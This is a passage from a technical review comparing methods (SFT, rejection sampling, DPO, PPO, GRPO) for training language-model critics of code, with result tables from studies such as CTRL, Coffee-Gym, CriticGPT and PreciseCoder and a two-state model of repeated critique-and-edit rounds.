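After SFT, the critic found fault with nearly everything, and GRPO made it more lenient. This fits what *Critique-RL* found in mathematics, where a reward for the correctness of the revised answer produced overly cautious critics. Subtracting the original answer's score from this reward didn't help, as expected, because that score is the same for every critique of an answer and so acts only as a baseline. A third reward, which gave 1.0 for repairing a wrong answer but only 0.2 for preserving a right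 one, produced aggressive critics, as that weighting would suggest.

On hard problems, a critic can sometimes earn the most reward by rarely asking for revisions. By the estimates above, the SFT critic's advice led the editor to repair about 4% of the wrong programs it revised and to break 61% of the correct ones. At those rates, asking for a revision raises the expected reward only if the program is at least 94% likely to be wrong. About 92% of the initial CodeContests programs were wrong, so a critic that could not tell correct programs from wrong ones would do best to approve them all. As the advice improves, this threshold falls, and the critic can ask for revisions more often.

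The GRPO critic's advice also led to larger rewrites. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, revised programs averaged 0.313 against their originals, compared with 0.482 when the untrained model critiqued its own work. Xie and colleagues see this as a willingness to recommend structural changes. It may also mean that the critic often tells the editor to start again with a different algorithm. A useful control would show the editor only the critic's verdict and a request for a new attempt, similar to the "Improve the answer" prompt that Akyürek and colleagues tested. If that worked nearly as well, the explanation of the bug would be adding little.

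### Why PPO may have been unstable in CTRL

Chae and colleagues got their best critic from PPO, while Xie and colleagues abandoned PPO because its value network was unstable. The evidence of instability is a single curve of the network's average prediction during training. Xie and colleagues report no score for a critic trained with PPO, so their experiment doesn't show that PPO would have produced a worse critic than GRPO. More samples or better tuning might have stabilized the network.

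The two projects used critics of different sizes, 32 billion parameters in CTRL and 7 billion in Coffee-Gym. Size alone seems an unlikely cause, since a larger value network should predict rewards at least as well. It does make each run more expensive, which leaves less room for tuning. Before training anything, Xie and colleagues also tested untrained critics of several sizes with test results in view, and there the small models caused the trouble. A 7-billion-parameter critic lowered the score of an editor of the same size by a third. (The percentages fit a fall from nine solved problems to six, so this is weak evidence.)

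The difference in rewards is a more plausible cause. If a critique raises the share of passed tests from 30% to 60%, Coffee-Gym's reward doubles while CTRL's stays at zero. On a bug where one critique in twenty leads to a full repair, CTRL's value network is trained on nineteen zeros for every success, and the text of the critiques may do little to explain why one succeeded and the others failed.

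CTRL's training data also mixed correct programs, fixable ones and ones the editor could almost never repair, so much of the variation in reward was between programs rather than between critiques of the same program. GRPO's group average removes the variation between programs, whereas a value network has to learn how hard each program is to repair.

The editor could matter even more. CoffeeEval's editor, a DeepSeek-Coder model, had been trained to respond differently to good and bad critiques. At its repair rates, and with equal numbers of right and wrong critiques, a critique's correctness explains 5.8% of the variance in pass/fail outcomes, compared with 0.6% for the same editor before that training. Training the editor thus gave a value network about ten times as much signal. CTRL used an ordinary Qwen2.5-Coder as its editor, and Xie and colleagues did not measure how its success depended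 on whether the critique was right. If it resembled the untrained DeepSeek-Coder, the outcomes that the value network had to predict were close to pure noise.

Rerunning CTRL's PPO stage with the share of passed tests as the reward would test one of these explanations, and replacing its editor with CoffeeEval's would test another. Until someone runs these experiments, the instability is a reason to try GRPO first, but only a weak reason to doubt the Coffee-Gym result.

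### DPO after supervised fine-tuning

Gandhi and colleagues measured what DPO adds to SFT when the critic advises a coding agent while it works. They fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on critiques that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from agents' attempts at 500 training issues. SFT taught the form of a critique well. It raised the share of the 8-billion-parameter critic's outputs that followed the requested format from 43.4% to 85.8%, and reduced the share with made-up commands from 19.3% to zero.

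The content was harder to learn. In a sample of 132 critiques, a judge model rated 67% of Claude's as both correct and specific, but only 29% of the SFT critic's. Another 53% of the SFT critic's critiques pointed in the right direction but weren't specific enough, and 18% suggested the wrong steps.

DPO was meant to close this gap. The SFT critic wrote ten critiques at each point in an agent's attempt, and Claude picked the best and the worst. The team kept a pair only if the best critique was both correct and clear and the worst was not. The preferences therefore came from Claude's opinion of the advice, and the agent's eventual success played no part. (The team had also decided against filtering the SFT critiques by outcome, because the outcome depends more on the agent than on the critic.)

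They tested the critics on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. The table gives the share of issues that each agent resolved:

| Agent | No critic | 4B critic, untrained | 4B, SFT | 4B, SFT and DPO | 8B, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 11.4% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 24.2% | 26.2% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 9.8% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
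| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 31.2% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 27.6% | 28.2% | 29.4% |

DPO improved the SFT critic's results by 0.6 to 5.0 points, with an average of 2.5. SFT had already added 5.9 points over the untrained critic, so most of the benefit of training came from imitating Claude. SFT did much better here than in CTRL or in the experiments of Moon and colleagues. One likely reason is that the critic comments on an agent's conduct, such as repeating a failed command. Such mistakes are visible in the record, whereas finding a bug in a short program requires working out what the code does.

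The 8-billion-parameter critic trained with SFT alone beat the smaller DPO critic on GLM-4.7-Flash and o3-mini but lost to it on the other four agents. On average, doubling the critic's size added 1.8 points, and DPO added slightly more. The team lacked the compute to train the larger critic with DPO, so it is unknown whether the two gains would add up.

The paper tests the best critic for each agent against no critic, and all six gains are significant. DPO's gains over SFT are less certain. Under the unpaired formula, only the 5.0-point gain on GPT-OSS-20B is significant. DPO beats SFT for all six agents, which would happen once in 64 times if either critic were equally likely to win each comparison. But the agents worked on the same issues with the same two critics, so the six comparisons are not independent. Each score is also the better of two runs, one with critiques every five steps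 and one with critiques every ten, so the results partly reflect luck.

The team could have included rejection sampling with little extra work by fine-tuning the SFT critic on the critique Claude chose as the best of the ten. Without this control, the 2.5 points could come from imitating selected critiques, training against bad ones, or both. The experiment also has no online method, so it can't show whether generating new critiques during training would have helped further.

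### Judging the critique or judging the revision

Gandhi et al. and Chae et al. both used DPO on the best and worst of ten critiques. One team chose these by asking a model which critique was better, and the other by running the revised program. Yu et al. compared these two kinds of preference more directly, but they also changed the loss.

Their baseline trained the critic with DPO on the preferences of a judge model, Qwen-2.5-72B, which compared two critiques of the same answer. Their method, RCO, used the squared-error loss described earlier. Its reward, which they call critique utility, was the share of five revisions that the same judge preferred to the original answer.

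For code, they measured utility with GPT-4 as the judge and also ran the revised programs on two test suites, MBPP and MBPP+. Each cell gives the results for the untrained critic, the DPO critic and the RCO critic, in that order:

| Starting critic | Utility for code | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 59.7 / 62.1 / 72.5 | 36.2 / 36.4 / 39.7 | 34.7 / 35.1 / 38.4 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 61.1 / 69.2 / 70.1 | 38.2 / 38.6 / 39.9 | 35.1 / 35.8 / 37.7 |
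| LLaMA-3-8B | 73.1 / 70.5 / 78.3 | 39.3 / 39.0 / 41.1 | 37.7 / 39.6 / 40.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 63.1 / 70.2 / 72.3 | 34.1 / 34.9 / 38.8 | 32.9 / 34.0 / 37.2 |
| UltraCM-13B | 62.4 / 67.0 / 69.3 | 35.4 / 36.9 / 38.9 | 34.5 / 35.3 / 37.7 |

The utility column is biased toward RCO, because RCO trains on the same quantity with a different judge. The test results are a fairer comparison, and RCO won there too with all five critics. On MBPP, RCO averaged 2.5 points above DPO, which averaged only 0.5 points above the untrained critics. The initial programs scored 35.8% on MBPP and 32.9% on MBPP+ without any critique, so even RCO's gains were modest.

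GPT-4 also rated the revised code from 1 to 10, and DPO scored slightly higher for two of the five critics. Human raters favored RCO more clearly when they compared the two methods on 40 coding answers, with LLaMA-3-8B as the critic. They preferred RCO's critique in 17 cases and DPO's in 6. They preferred the revision based on RCO's critique in 27 cases and the one based on DPO's in 6.

Across all tasks, the raters' reasons suggest that DPO fell short because its critiques, though thorough in their analysis, were often vague about what to change. A judge given only the critique may reward a long list of plausible faults, but an editor needs instructions it can follow. This supports basing the reward on the revision and is a reason for caution about the judge-based preferences of Gandhi and colleagues, although they did tell their judge to look for clear instructions.

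The squared-error loss may account for some of the difference, because it uses the size of each reward. The amount of data is a less likely explanation, because RCO stayed ahead on the general quality measures even when trained with only two critiques per answer and one revision per critique. Training with DPO on pairs ranked by utility would separate the effect of the loss from that of the reward. If the result matched RCO, the reward would be responsible for the difference, and if it stayed near the DPO baseline, the loss would be.

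### Selecting critiques with a fixed reward model

A team with a good reward model could use it to select the critic's best critiques instead of training the critic. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* with CriticGPT, the GPT-4-based critic that OpenAI trained with PPO. Their experiment is still one of the few that compare selection with training while keeping the reward fixed.

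Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict their overall ratings, and PPO trained the critic against that reward model.

Inserting the bugs gave the raters something specific to look for, and they agreed more on whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Critics trained only on ratings of unaltered code did much worse in automated evaluations, which McAleese and colleagues attribute to a poorer reward model. The wrong critiques in the Coffee dataset serve a similar purpose to the inserted bugs.

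A critic that finds more real bugs also tends to report more false ones. Suppose a critic lists possible problems in order of confidence, and its first comment is right 60% of the time but its fifth only 10%. Adding the fifth comment gives it another chance to catch the bug, but that comment will be wrong 90% of the time. Stopping earlier avoids some false alarms but misses more bugs. The best place to stop depends on whether a missed bug or a false alarm is worse.

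CriticGPT lets its users choose by searching over critiques at the time of use. The critic starts four critiques, each with a comment on a quoted piece of code. The reward model keeps the best two, the critic extends each in four ways, and the process repeats until there are 28 candidates. The search then picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward} + \lambda \times \text{number of comments}$$

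where λ is a bonus for each comment. Take a critique with two comments and a reward of 1.0, and another with five comments and a reward of 0.4. The short one wins if λ is below 0.2, and the long one wins if λ is above it.

Without this search, the PPO critic invented fewer problems than the production version of ChatGPT, but its critiques could also be less comprehensive. Production ChatGPT had more training, and compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount, the PPO critic invented fewer problems and wrote more comprehensive critiques. When the search was added, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to production ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs.

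In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues applied the same search and reward model to ChatGPT, without training it as a critic. Its critiques became more comprehensive, but its rate of invented bugs and nitpicks could not get as low as CriticGPT's. The reward model presumably scored precise critiques highly, but the search could only select from what ChatGPT wrote. Ordinary best-of-28 selection can shift a model's output distribution by at most 2.4 nats of KL divergence. This search works in stages but faces a similar limit.

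This result is evidence against relying on a single round of rejection sampling. A critic that perfectly imitated the selected critiques would probably still perform close to ChatGPT with the search. It is weaker evidence about repeated rounds, because each round starts from a better critic. Critique length may also explain some of the gap. The team set λ relative to how much each model usually wrote, so ChatGPT's selected critiques averaged four to seven comments and CriticGPT's averaged two to five.

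When human contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted or edited them, the resulting critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. These critiques also had a better balance between comprehensiveness and false claims than either model achieved at any length setting.

### Training the verdict

A critic trained with a reward model or with tests of the revised program may still be unable to tell correct code from incorrect code. *Critique-RL* therefore first trains the critic to judge the original answer, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The second stage adds a reward for a correct revision. It also keeps the verdict reward and penalizes moving away from the first-stage critic, which keeps the critic's judgement from deteriorating.

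In *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026), a 30-billion-parameter critic reads the complete record of a coding agent's work, writes an analysis and decides whether the agent resolved the issue. For SFT, GPT-5.5 compared a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue and explained what made the difference. GRPO then used a reward based only on the verdict, +1 if correct and −1 if wrong, with no editor involved.

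On 43,445 held-out attempts, accuracy rose from 57% for the untrained model to 66% after SFT and 78% after GRPO. About 66% of the attempts succeeded, so a critic that always answered "resolved" would match the SFT critic's accuracy. The SFT critic was still more useful because it recognised 62% of the 14,704 failures, along with 67% of the successes. The untrained model recognised only 51 of the failures.

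GRPO raised accuracy by 12 points. The share of successes the critic recognised rose to 85%, but the share of failures it recognised rose by less than 2 points, to 64%. As in CTRL, the main effect was that the critic rejected good work less often. That is valuable if the next step is an edit that could break something, but it does little for a team that wants to catch more failures.

GRPO also used far more data than SFT, training on 91.3% of the attempts for 533 hours, while SFT used the other 8.7% and took about 15 hours. Hu and Chong could easily have tried rejection sampling on GRPO's share of the attempts, by sampling several analyses and keeping those with a correct verdict, but they did not. They have not yet evaluated the written analyses either, so it is unknown whether these would help an editor.

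Cao and He trained a critic together with the model that writes the code, but used reinforcement learning only for the code-writing model. The critic learned, through a supervised loss, to predict test verdicts, score passing programs above failing ones, and name the type of failure, such as a timeout or a wrong import. The experiment therefore can't compare PPO or DPO with SFT for critics, but it bears on the value of fresh data because the critic trained on programs that the code-writing model had just produced. This critic ranked a random passing program above a random failing one 72.8% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a separately trained critic and 60.4% for a prompted one.

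The critic improved the finished system mostly through its scores. Average pass@1 on six benchmarks was 44.9% for a model trained with GRPO alone and 48.3% with the critic. When Cao and He limited the system to one round of candidate programs, so that the code-writing model never received the written feedback, it still scored 46.9%. The feedback and the extra attempts that came with it therefore account for 1.4 of the 3.4 points gained, and the other 2.0 came from using the critic's scores in training and to choose which programs to run.

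Another project with almost the same name, *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), uses tests instead of written critiques. It trained one agent to write a test for a reported bug and another to repair the code until it passed that test. SFT followed by GRPO raised the share of valid tests from 22.2% to 62.2%. A valid test fails on the faulty code and passes on the reference repair, which is a more direct check than any available for written critiques. The reward was higher if a test also separated correct from incorrect repairs by other models, but it never depended on whether the repair agent succeeded, so lucky repairs could not distort it.

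On SWE-bench Verified, the untrained repair agent did worse with poor tests than with none. It resolved 61.2% of issues without tests, 57.3% with tests from the untrained test writer and 65.3% with tests from GPT-5.6. Weak written critiques were similarly harmful in Moon and colleagues' experiments. In both cases, the feedback was worth following only after training had improved it.

### The comparison each experiment supports

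*Critique-RL* is the only one of these projects with a repeated rejection-sampling baseline. The table includes only projects that train models to write critiques or analyses. It therefore omits a rubric-supervised critic that Hu and Chong also list (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), because that critic learns by classifying agents' behaviour into several categories.

| Study | Methods compared | Reward or training signal | Gain | Missing arm |
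|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | SFT; SFT then GRPO | Revised program passes every test | CodeContests: 8.36% to 11.76% | Rejection sampling, DPO, a score for PPO |
| Gandhi and colleagues | SFT; SFT then DPO | Claude's choice of best and worst critique | 0.6 to 5.0 points over SFT | Rejection sampling, any online method |
| Yu and colleagues | DPO; squared-error loss | Judge's view of the critique for DPO, of the revisions for RCO | MBPP: 1.4 to 3.9 points over DPO | DPO on revision scores, rejection sampling, PPO |
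| McAleese and colleagues | Selection alone; PPO; PPO with selection | Reward model trained on human ratings | Fewer invented bugs than selection alone could reach | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, DPO |
| *Critique-RL* | Repeated rejection sampling; PPO | Correct revised answer in mathematics | 0.6 points for PPO on average | DPO, any test on code |
| Hu and Chong | SFT; SFT then GRPO | Correct verdict | Accuracy: 66% to 78% | Rejection sampling, DPO, a test of the analyses |
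| Cao and He | Separate training; joint training | Supervised verdicts, rankings and failure types | Correct rankings: 67.5% to 72.8% | Rejection sampling, DPO or PPO for the critic |

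## The same methods compared on models that write code

Few experiments compare PPO, DPO and rejection sampling on code critics, so this section looks at models that write or repair programs themselves. The evidence is by analogy, because these models are trained with the same losses and often the same kind of tests, but their output is tested directly, without an editor revising the code first.

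### Rejection sampling and DPO on the same programs

Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, had three models write eight programs for each problem and used tests to sort them into correct and incorrect. They then drew one of each at random, which gave about 3,000 pairs. Rejection sampling trained a model on the correct programs alone, while DPO used the pairs. The team also swapped the pairs of CodeQwen and DeepSeek-Coder, so that each learned from programs the other had written. The table gives pass@1 in percent:

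| Model and training | MBPP | MBPP+ | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 7B, before training | 78.3 | 66.7 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| Rejection sampling | 76.7 | 66.7 | 79.3 | 73.8 |
| DPO, own pairs | 80.4 | 68.8 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| DPO, DeepSeek-Coder's pairs | 79.9 | 68.3 | 86.0 | 79.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, before training | 74.3 | 65.1 | 76.8 | 70.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 71.7 | 63.5 | 76.8 | 70.1 |
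| DPO, own pairs | 76.5 | 67.7 | 78.7 | 73.2 |
| DPO, CodeQwen's pairs | 73.5 | 64.0 | 77.4 | 69.5 |
| CodeLlama 7B, before training | 54.8 | 45.8 | 39.0 | 32.3 |
| Rejection sampling | 55.6 | 45.5 | 36.0 | 30.5 |
| DPO, own pairs | 57.1 | 46.6 | 42.7 | 34.8 |

DPO on a model's own pairs improved every score. Rejection sampling lowered nine of the twelve scores and raised only one, although Miao and colleagues write that it helped too. A likely reason for the poor results is that these models had already been fine-tuned heavily, and a model learns little from a correct program it can already write. No single DPO gain over the starting model is significant under the unpaired formula, so the consistency across models is better evidence.

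Training on CodeQwen's pairs lowered DeepSeek-Coder's scores on three of the four tests by about a point each. These drops are small enough to be chance. If they are real, DeepSeek-Coder may have learned to avoid mistakes it rarely made. Poor programs are an unlikely cause, because CodeQwen was the stronger model.

### PPO against DPO

DPO did far worse on competition problems. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Code Llama models on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. PPO got a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. For an iterative version of DPO, the model wrote five programs per problem and the tests labelled them. Each cell gives the share of introductory, interview and competition problems that the model solved with at least one of five programs:

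| Model size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 / 7.8 / 2.8 | 20.9 / 3.4 / 1.3 | 29.4 / 7.6 / 2.4 |
| 13B | 33.7 / 8.7 / 3.6 | 33.0 / 8.0 / 2.8 | 36.4 / 11.5 / 4.6 |
| 34B | 38.6 / 10.1 / 3.9 | 34.2 / 9.3 / 3.7 | 44.4 / 18.0 / 9.1 |

On CodeContests, the 34B model could write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten that did well on the public tests. It solved 15.2% of the problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and 3.2% after iterative DPO. After ordinary DPO, it wrote meaningless snippets and solved none.

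The ordinary DPO run took its correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not from the model. The iterative version on APPS also used a correct solution from the dataset whenever all five of the model's programs failed. On the hardest problems, the preferred program was therefore often one the model would never have written, and DPO could lower its loss by learning to tell dataset programs from the model's own. This makes the experiment a poor guide to the best-against-worst DPO critic of Chae and colleagues, which learned only from the SFT critic's own critiques.

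PPO also needed several changes to work well. With a batch size of 64, it lowered the 34B model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, well below iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model towards the model in training raised it to 44.4%. A team that stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that PPO doesn't work on code, so I would not treat the unstable PPO run that Xie and colleagues abandoned as strong evidence against the method.

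The gap between PPO and DPO is smaller when the reward comes from preferences. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter chat model on five general preference datasets, with a learned reward model for PPO and no unit tests. The starting model scored 45.1% on coding, while PPO averaged 46.4% and DPO 43.5%, so more than half of PPO's 2.9-point lead came from DPO making the model worse. Neither method improved the coding of the newer Llama 3 8B, which started at 56.4% and scored 55.6% after DPO and 55.9% or 55.0% after PPO, depending on the reward model.

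These results are more relevant to critics trained from human ratings, such as CriticGPT, than to critics trained from tests. In the largest comparison, PPO training took about three days, plus ten hours for its reward model, while DPO took nine hours.

### Rejection sampling with fresh samples

None of these experiments drew new samples for rejection sampling as the model improved. Xiong and colleagues did so in mathematics, where the clipped version of rejection sampling nearly matched GRPO, although the model's answers became less varied. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 partly fixed this, keeping the Llama model's answers more varied and improving its results late in training.

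*RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that, under the usual assumptions about language-model training, GRPO reduces to repeated fine-tuning on filtered samples. In its experiments on school mathematics and number puzzles, a version of this fine-tuning that used both correct and incorrect answers performed about as well as GRPO. Because it used both, the result is not evidence that training can do without incorrect answers.

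*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) later found a much larger gap. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 100 counting problems, such as filtering a range of integers and adding up those that remain. Rejection sampling drew 192 answers per problem from the starting model and trained on all the correct ones. Chaudhry did 27 tuning runs for rejection sampling but used a single published recipe for GRPO. With 19,200 sampled answers for each method, GRPO led by 8.4 points when the training problems were easy and 9.2 points when their difficulty was mixed.

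A third set contained 73 problems that the starting model sometimes solved. GRPO raised the score on these from 67.3% to 77.8%, while rejection sampling left it no better, at 66.9%. Three rounds of rejection sampling reached 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap between the two methods. That gain is only slightly larger than the change of up to 2.3 points that Chaudhry saw when re-evaluating the same model on another machine.

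The two findings are compatible. Xiong and colleagues drew new answers at every iteration, using a pool of about 860,000 problems, whereas Chaudhry's repeated version refreshed its samples three times and GRPO refreshed them 300 times. This is some evidence that drawing forty critiques from Coffee-Gym's SFT critic instead of ten would not have matched PPO.

But Chaudhry's rejection sampling was at a disadvantage because it kept every correct answer, which filled the training set with easy problems. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, yet they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training examples. Most of GRPO's gain on that set came from hard problems, where training raised its score from 29.0% to 58.0%. Coffee-Gym kept one critique per program, so easy bugs could not crowd out hard ones in this way.

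### Comparisons on code since 2025

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs that are both correct and fast. Their SFT used the fastest correct program sampled for each problem, which makes it a form of rejection sampling. RLOO is a relative of GRPO that compares each output with the average of the others in its group. EvalPerf and Mercury are two benchmarks for fast code, and higher speed scores are better:

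| Training | EvalPerf, pass@1 | Mercury, pass@1 | Mercury, speed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 77.2% | 74.8 |
| Fastest correct program | 79.2% | 83.2% | 66.4 |
| DPO, half of the pairs about speed | 81.9% | 85.5% | 72.2 |
| DPO, pairs about correctness only | 87.2% | 87.1% | 71.5 |
| GRPO | 81.4% | 87.5% | 79.2 |
| RLOO | 82.5% | 89.9% | 76.0 |

Training on the fastest correct programs made the model's code slower on Mercury. Feng and colleagues suggest that, on hard problems, the few correct programs the starting model finds are mostly brute force, so even the fastest is slow. A critic could have the same problem if the best of its ten critiques is still poor. On correctness, though, DPO did about as well as the online methods once all its preference pairs were based on correctness.

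Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, come closer to a critic's task, because their models start from a faulty program and have to find the bug. They tested on 1,205 programs with single-line bugs, and on 1,512 correct programs that the models should have left alone:

| Training | Bugs repaired, 4B | Bugs repaired, 9B | Correct programs left alone, 4B | Correct programs left alone, 9B |
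|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 41.2% | 30.6% | 36.6% |
| Rejection sampling | 41.2% | 47.9% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| DPO | 51.5% | 56.6% | 30.6% | 41.3% |
| GRPO | 55.1% | 63.9% | 19.3% | 30.7% |

Of all the results on code, this one has the order of methods closest to Coffee-Gym's. DPO beats rejection sampling by a wide margin at both model sizes, and GRPO's 7.3-point lead over DPO at 9B is 3.7 standard errors even under the unpaired formula. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that all three methods scored about 78% on a similar repair task.

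Their reinforcement learning also rewarded small edits, which may explain part of the disagreement. When Zhan and colleagues tried a version of GRPO that penalises large edits, its lead over DPO shrank to 2.7 points for the 9B model and 1.8 points for the 4B model.

Coding agents should offer the most realistic comparison, but rejection sampling is usually used differently there. *CodeScout* (2026) notes that many projects collect successful attempts from a stronger model and train a smaller one on them, while newer projects use reinforcement learning without a stronger model. A difference in results between the two approaches could therefore come from the stronger model's help as well as from the training method.

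Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 72-billion-parameter agent without a teacher model, using rejection sampling first and then reinforcement learning. The agent initially resolved 11.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. One round of rejection sampling, on 6,548 of its own successful attempts, raised this to 20.5%, largely by teaching it to format commands properly. Reinforcement learning with a method related to GRPO then raised it to 39.0%. This further gain of 18.5 points doesn't measure the advantage of reinforcement learning over rejection sampling, because reinforcement learning started from the model that rejection sampling had produced, and there was no comparison with further rounds of rejection sampling from that same model.

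### Where the analogy fails

The editor makes a critique's score much noisier than a program's. Since CoffeeEval separates right from wrong critiques only about a quarter as well as a perfect reward would, a critic needs roughly 17 times as many samples for an equally reliable signal, if each update is otherwise equally noisy. An editor run on a fresh critique therefore gives less training signal than a fresh program gives a code-writing model. A team with a fixed set of critiques could instead use those runs to score each critique several times, then reuse the scores throughout training.

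Zhan and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning of their 9-billion-parameter models could help a larger model. They gave it to an untrained 27-billion-parameter model, which continued from it and wrote the repair. The larger model repaired 73.8% of the programs with only its own reasoning, 66.4% with the untrained small model's reasoning, and 74.2% with the GRPO-trained one's. GRPO had improved the small model's own repairs by 22.7 points, but the trained model's reasoning improved the larger model's repairs by only 0.4 points over its own reasoning alone.

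Two training methods ranked differently at repairing programs and at helping the larger model repair them. PreciseCoder, the team's own method, adds a reward for edits whose lines prove necessary to the repair. Models trained with it repaired slightly fewer programs than the GRPO model (62.5% against 63.9%), but their reasoning helped the larger model more, bringing it to 76.6% on average. These differences are small, and the larger model was given reasoning traces rather than critiques.

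Many critiques can also lead to the same fix. In about a third of the groups of six that Zhan and colleagues analysed, all six repairs were the same working program. An editor could have written those repairs after six quite different critiques, some clear and some wrong, and the outcome reward would have scored all six critiques the same. However, the loss of variety that held back rejection sampling in mathematics may matter less for a critic. A critic can settle on one way of saying that a loop should start at 0 without harm, as long as it keeps checking for different bugs.

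Finally, a critic can find fault with correct code, a risk that doesn't arise when a model writes a program from scratch. In Zhan and colleagues' results, GRPO repaired the most bugs but left the fewest correct programs unchanged. Its extra edits were mostly harmless. At 9B, it broke 11.4% of the correct programs, compared with 13.4% for DPO and 15.1% for rejection sampling. But a person reading a critic's reports would have to check every false alarm, including those that wouldn't lead to a broken program.

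The GRPO training data had contained only faulty programs. When the team added about 20% correct ones and rewarded the model for leaving them unchanged, the 4B model left 73.7% of the correct test programs unchanged, up from 19.3%. However, its repair rate on faulty programs fell from 55.1% to 50.6%.

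## Repeated rounds of critique and editing

Most critic results so far come from a single editing round. But a critic can also read the revised program and ask for another revision, and this loop can repeat for as many rounds as the budget allows. The programs might improve with each round, but the critiques can improve only if the critic keeps learning. Chae et al. and Xie et al. both ran repeated rounds with critics that had finished training, so their results show only whether the programs improve.

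### Five rounds with the Coffee-Gym critics

Chae and colleagues ran five rounds of critique and editing with four of their critics, trained with SFT, rejection sampling, DPO and PPO. OpenCodeInterpreter-DS-7B wrote the initial programs for the 164 HumanEval problems and edited them, so the critics critiqued a model's mistakes rather than the human mistakes in their training data. PPO and DPO led rejection sampling, as noted above. Chae and colleagues also report that pass@1 kept rising over successive rounds with the PPO critic.

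The scores appear only in a chart, whose vertical axis runs from 78% to 84%. All four critics' scores over the five rounds therefore fall within a range of about 6 points, or ten problems. A single score near 80% has a standard error of 3.1 points.

A paired comparison would remove much of that noise, since the critics presumably started from the same programs. But even in the most favourable case, where one critic leads to a solution for every problem that another does plus a few more, the lead has to be at least six problems, or 3.7 points, to be significant. That is more than half the height of the chart. (Such a lead of five problems, in either direction, would happen by chance one time in 16.) The order of the critics here agrees with the main comparison but adds little to it, especially since the repeated test presumably used the same trained critics.

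The paper doesn't state whether the critics also read programs that were already correct. If the loop covered only failing programs, the score could not fall, and each round gave the editor another try at the 36 or so problems still unsolved. Repairing one in 16 failing programs per round would raise the score from 78% to 84%, and an editor might do that without using the critiques. If the critics read every program, a steady rise would be more impressive, because the Coffee dataset contains no correct programs, so the critics could not have learned from it to leave correct programs alone.

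### Five rounds with CTRL

Xie and colleagues trained their GRPO critic on single rounds, but they tested it on up to five, still stopping early whenever the critic approved the program. These are the pass@1 scores with Qwen2.5-Coder as the editor:

| Critic | CodeContests, 1 round | 5 rounds | LiveCodeBench, 1 round | 5 rounds | MBPP+, 1 round | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.36% | 9.21% | 32.14% | 29.64% | 77.83% | 76.03% |
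| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 12.48% | 32.32% | 32.86% | 77.46% | 74.60% |
| CTRL | 11.76% | 16.24% | 33.21% | 33.39% | 78.84% | 78.68% |

With the CTRL critic, the number of correct programs on CodeContests rose from 65 out of 825 to 97 after one round and 134 after five. The share of correct programs was 14.18% after two rounds and 15.15% after three. Results on the two easier benchmarks barely changed after the first round.

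After five rounds with the untrained critic, scores on LiveCodeBench and MBPP+ were below their starting values of 30.54% and 77.83%. GPT-4o's critiques lowered the MBPP+ score even more, with 4.34% corrections and 7.57% regressions over five rounds. Extra rounds mainly risk breaking correct programs when most programs are already correct.

The CTRL critic largely avoided this problem on CodeContests. Its corrections rose from 4.73% after one round to 9.21% after five, while its regressions were 0.85% both times. The stopping rule probably helped, because a correct program is not edited again once the critic has approved it.

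### A two-state model of the loop

Xie and colleagues describe the loop with a simple model in which each program is either right or wrong. In every round, a right program stays right with probability $p_{cc}$, and a wrong program becomes right with probability $p_{cw}$. If $s_t$ is the share of right programs after t rounds, then

$$s_{t+1} = p_{cc}\,s_t + p_{cw}\,(1 - s_t)$$

The share approaches a limit at which each round repairs as many programs as it breaks:

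$$s^* = \frac{p_{cw}}{1 - p_{cc} + p_{cw}}$$

The distance to the limit shrinks by a factor of $p_{cc} - p_{cw}$ in each round.

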